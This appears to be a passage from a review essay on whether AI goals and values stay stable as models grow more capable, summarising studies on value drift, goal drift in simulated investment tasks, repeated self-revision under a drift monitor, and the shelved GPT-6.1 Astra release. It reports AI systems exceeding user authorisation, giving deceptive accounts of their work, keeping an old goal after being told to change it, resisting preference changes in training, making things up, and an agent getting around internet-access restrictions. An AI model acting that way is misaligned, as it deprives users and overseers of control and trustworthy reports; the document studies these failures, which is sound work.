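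A broader survey seems to suggest the opposite. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, then scored the models and about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on ten basic values, such as achievement, security and power. Among the models they report in detail, the leading ones they class as closed averaged 0.98 from the human mean, and the open ones, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, averaged 0.75. The more capable group was therefore less like people than the weaker one. For comparison, the typical distance between people was 0.53.

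Successive releases from one company don't show a steady trend either. The distance from the human mean was 1.08 for GPT-3.5, 0.95 for GPT-4o, 1.03 for GPT-4.1 and 0.97 for GPT-5. The closed and open models differ in training as well as size, so the survey doesn't show that capability moves models away from people. The paper also describes the closed models' values as more concentrated, but in its own figures their answers are more spread out than the open models' answers. Still, the survey is a good reason not to extend Takemoto's trend from traffic dilemmas to human values in general.

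Both studies mostly compare separately trained models. Step-by-step reasoning is a little closer to upgrading a single system, because the same network, with unchanged parameters, often performs better when it reasons first. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning changed the values models expressed. Hedonism rose by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047, while power fell by 0.014. They illustrate the shift with four models. The change was mostly towards the human average in models trained to follow instructions, but its direction was less consistent in models without that training.

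Reasoning also changed how much the models' answers depended on the situation in the prompt. Descriptions of economic pressure, social norms or hierarchy affected the answers 10% to 14% less, while descriptions of risk affected them 13% more. So even a little more reasoning, with no further training, can change the values a model expresses. The model's goals may not have changed, since a person who thinks carefully about a survey question may also give a different answer without wanting anything new.

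A trend among weak models can also reverse among stronger ones. Adil Amin's *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compared scores on two benchmarks for 63 models trained only to predict text. One benchmark tests reasoning by asking for the sensible continuation of a passage, and the other tests truthfulness. In many model families, the small models became less truthful as their reasoning improved, but above a certain size the two scores rose together. That size ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another. The tradeoff never appeared in two families trained on carefully selected data.

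If the pattern is real, someone who had tested only small models might have wrongly predicted that more capable ones would be less truthful. A sudden jump past the turning point would give observers no chance to correct that prediction. Another trend could just as easily reverse for the worse.

The pattern is less certain than Amin's paper suggests. In Pythia, its best-studied model family, reasoning and truthfulness have a correlation of −0.989 across eight models. Amin puts the turning point for that family at 3.5 billion parameters, but his 95% interval extends from 2.9 billion to 13.4 billion, past the largest Pythia model's 12 billion. Truthfulness scores also depend on what a model knows, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model cares more about telling the truth.

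### Keeping a goal through a long task

An agent could also drift from its goal while it works, without any change to its parameters. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. They instructed each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals required buying different shares. They then sent the model emails and news stories that pressured it to pursue the other goal, but never instructed it to switch.

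The researchers measured drift as the drop in the share of money invested in line with the goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, models told to maximise profit scored from 0.51 to 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions scored from 0.25 to 0.37. All four models drifted to some degree, but stronger wording greatly reduced the drift. When also told that this was its only goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to it almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

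Arike and colleagues also looked for early signs that an instrumental goal could turn into a permanent one. They told models to pursue one goal for a while as a step towards another, such as making money first to cut emissions later. The longer a model had spent on the instrumental goal, the worse it was at returning to the main one. The researchers found evidence that models increasingly repeat the pattern of their earlier actions as the record of those actions grows, which is a simpler explanation than the instrumental goal becoming terminal. They make no claims about the models' internal states.

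*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reran the original simulation with clearer instructions and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any newer model, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. GPT-4o mini, the one older model, still drifted.

They then let GPT-4o mini run the portfolio for 30 steps and drift away from the profit goal before a newer model took over. The newer model was given the original instructions and a record of everything GPT-4o mini had done. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had not drifted on their own, but now they generally moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to recognise the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

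Every model but GPT-5.1 failed a harder version of the handover. GPT-4o mini spent 32 steps reducing emissions as an instrumental goal, then kept doing so for another ten steps when it should have switched to profit. A newer model then took over. Most of the newer models recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable shares, but they didn't sell the low-emission shares they had inherited.

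These handovers resemble, on a very small scale, a more capable successor taking over from a weaker system. The successors had the goal in writing and didn't need to infer it from the old system's behaviour, but several still followed that behaviour. So a complete record of the old goal may not be enough if the record also contains many examples of the old system failing to pursue it. However, Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room and found that inherited drift depended heavily on the environment.

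Resistance to change isn't always desirable either. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers instructed it to minimise emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They may not have detected the change, or they may have given more weight to their earlier actions. In both cases, a developer would have trouble correcting the system's goal. There is also evidence that some models act to keep training from changing their preferences.

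### Repeated self-improvement

*SAHOO* comes closer to the loop that people worry about, because it tests a model that critiques and revises its work over many cycles. The experiment ran Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 189 tasks split equally between programming, mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 cycles each. An index measured how far the answers drifted from the original model's in wording, meaning, structure and statistical pattern.

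| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

The researchers set the danger level for drift at 0.44, so all three averages look safe. They also listed rules the model shouldn't break. It broke none of them on programming or mathematics, but it broke them 170 times on the truthfulness tasks, and 91 of those cases involved making things up. Truthfulness also improved least. Perhaps both happened because a false answer can become more polished without becoming more accurate.

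The low drift scores don't show that the model would have kept its goals without a monitor. The experiment stopped work on a task when its drift exceeded the danger level, which helped keep the averages down. This does show that a monitor can limit change. The index also can't distinguish a change of goal from a gain in skill, and a model could change its goal and still score low if the tasks never revealed the difference.

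The improvement was also small compared with a sudden jump in intelligence. Average quality across all the tasks rose by 13%, and the model was far from able to design a more intelligent successor. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that reached a stable answer within the limit, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The paper shows that researchers can monitor repeated revision, but it provides little evidence about whether goals would last through a long series of increasingly capable successors.

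### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at respecting users' limits. It could continue with a task without asking for permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

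The model was also less reliable at telling users what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

Jain described a trade-off that may help explain the problem. OpenAI had reduced what it calls model laziness, where a model gives up before finishing a difficult task. A model that gives up less easily may also be less likely to stop at a limit, because an obstacle and a limit can look alike. A missing password, for example, might be a fault to work around or a sign that the user hasn't authorised access.

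If that is the cause, the model may not have acquired a new terminal goal. It may be pursuing the task much as before, with more persistence and skill. The same behaviour could also come from training that rewarded finished tasks and so made completion matter more than the user's permission, which would be closer to a change of goal. Outsiders can't tell from the published descriptions which explanation is right. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression.

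Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes two related cases. In simulated tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain, which tamper with software that other systems rely on. Mint also reports that an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training on 20 September, though OpenAI said this was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra.

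These results are evidence against the hope that more capable models will automatically be better at doing what people authorise. They don't show that more capable models are generally worse at it, since the newer models in the investment simulation followed their instructions better than the older one. Whether a new model stays within its limits seems to depend on what its developers trained it to do as well as on how capable it is. OpenAI was able to find the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra in tests and withhold the model from the public while it looked for the cause.
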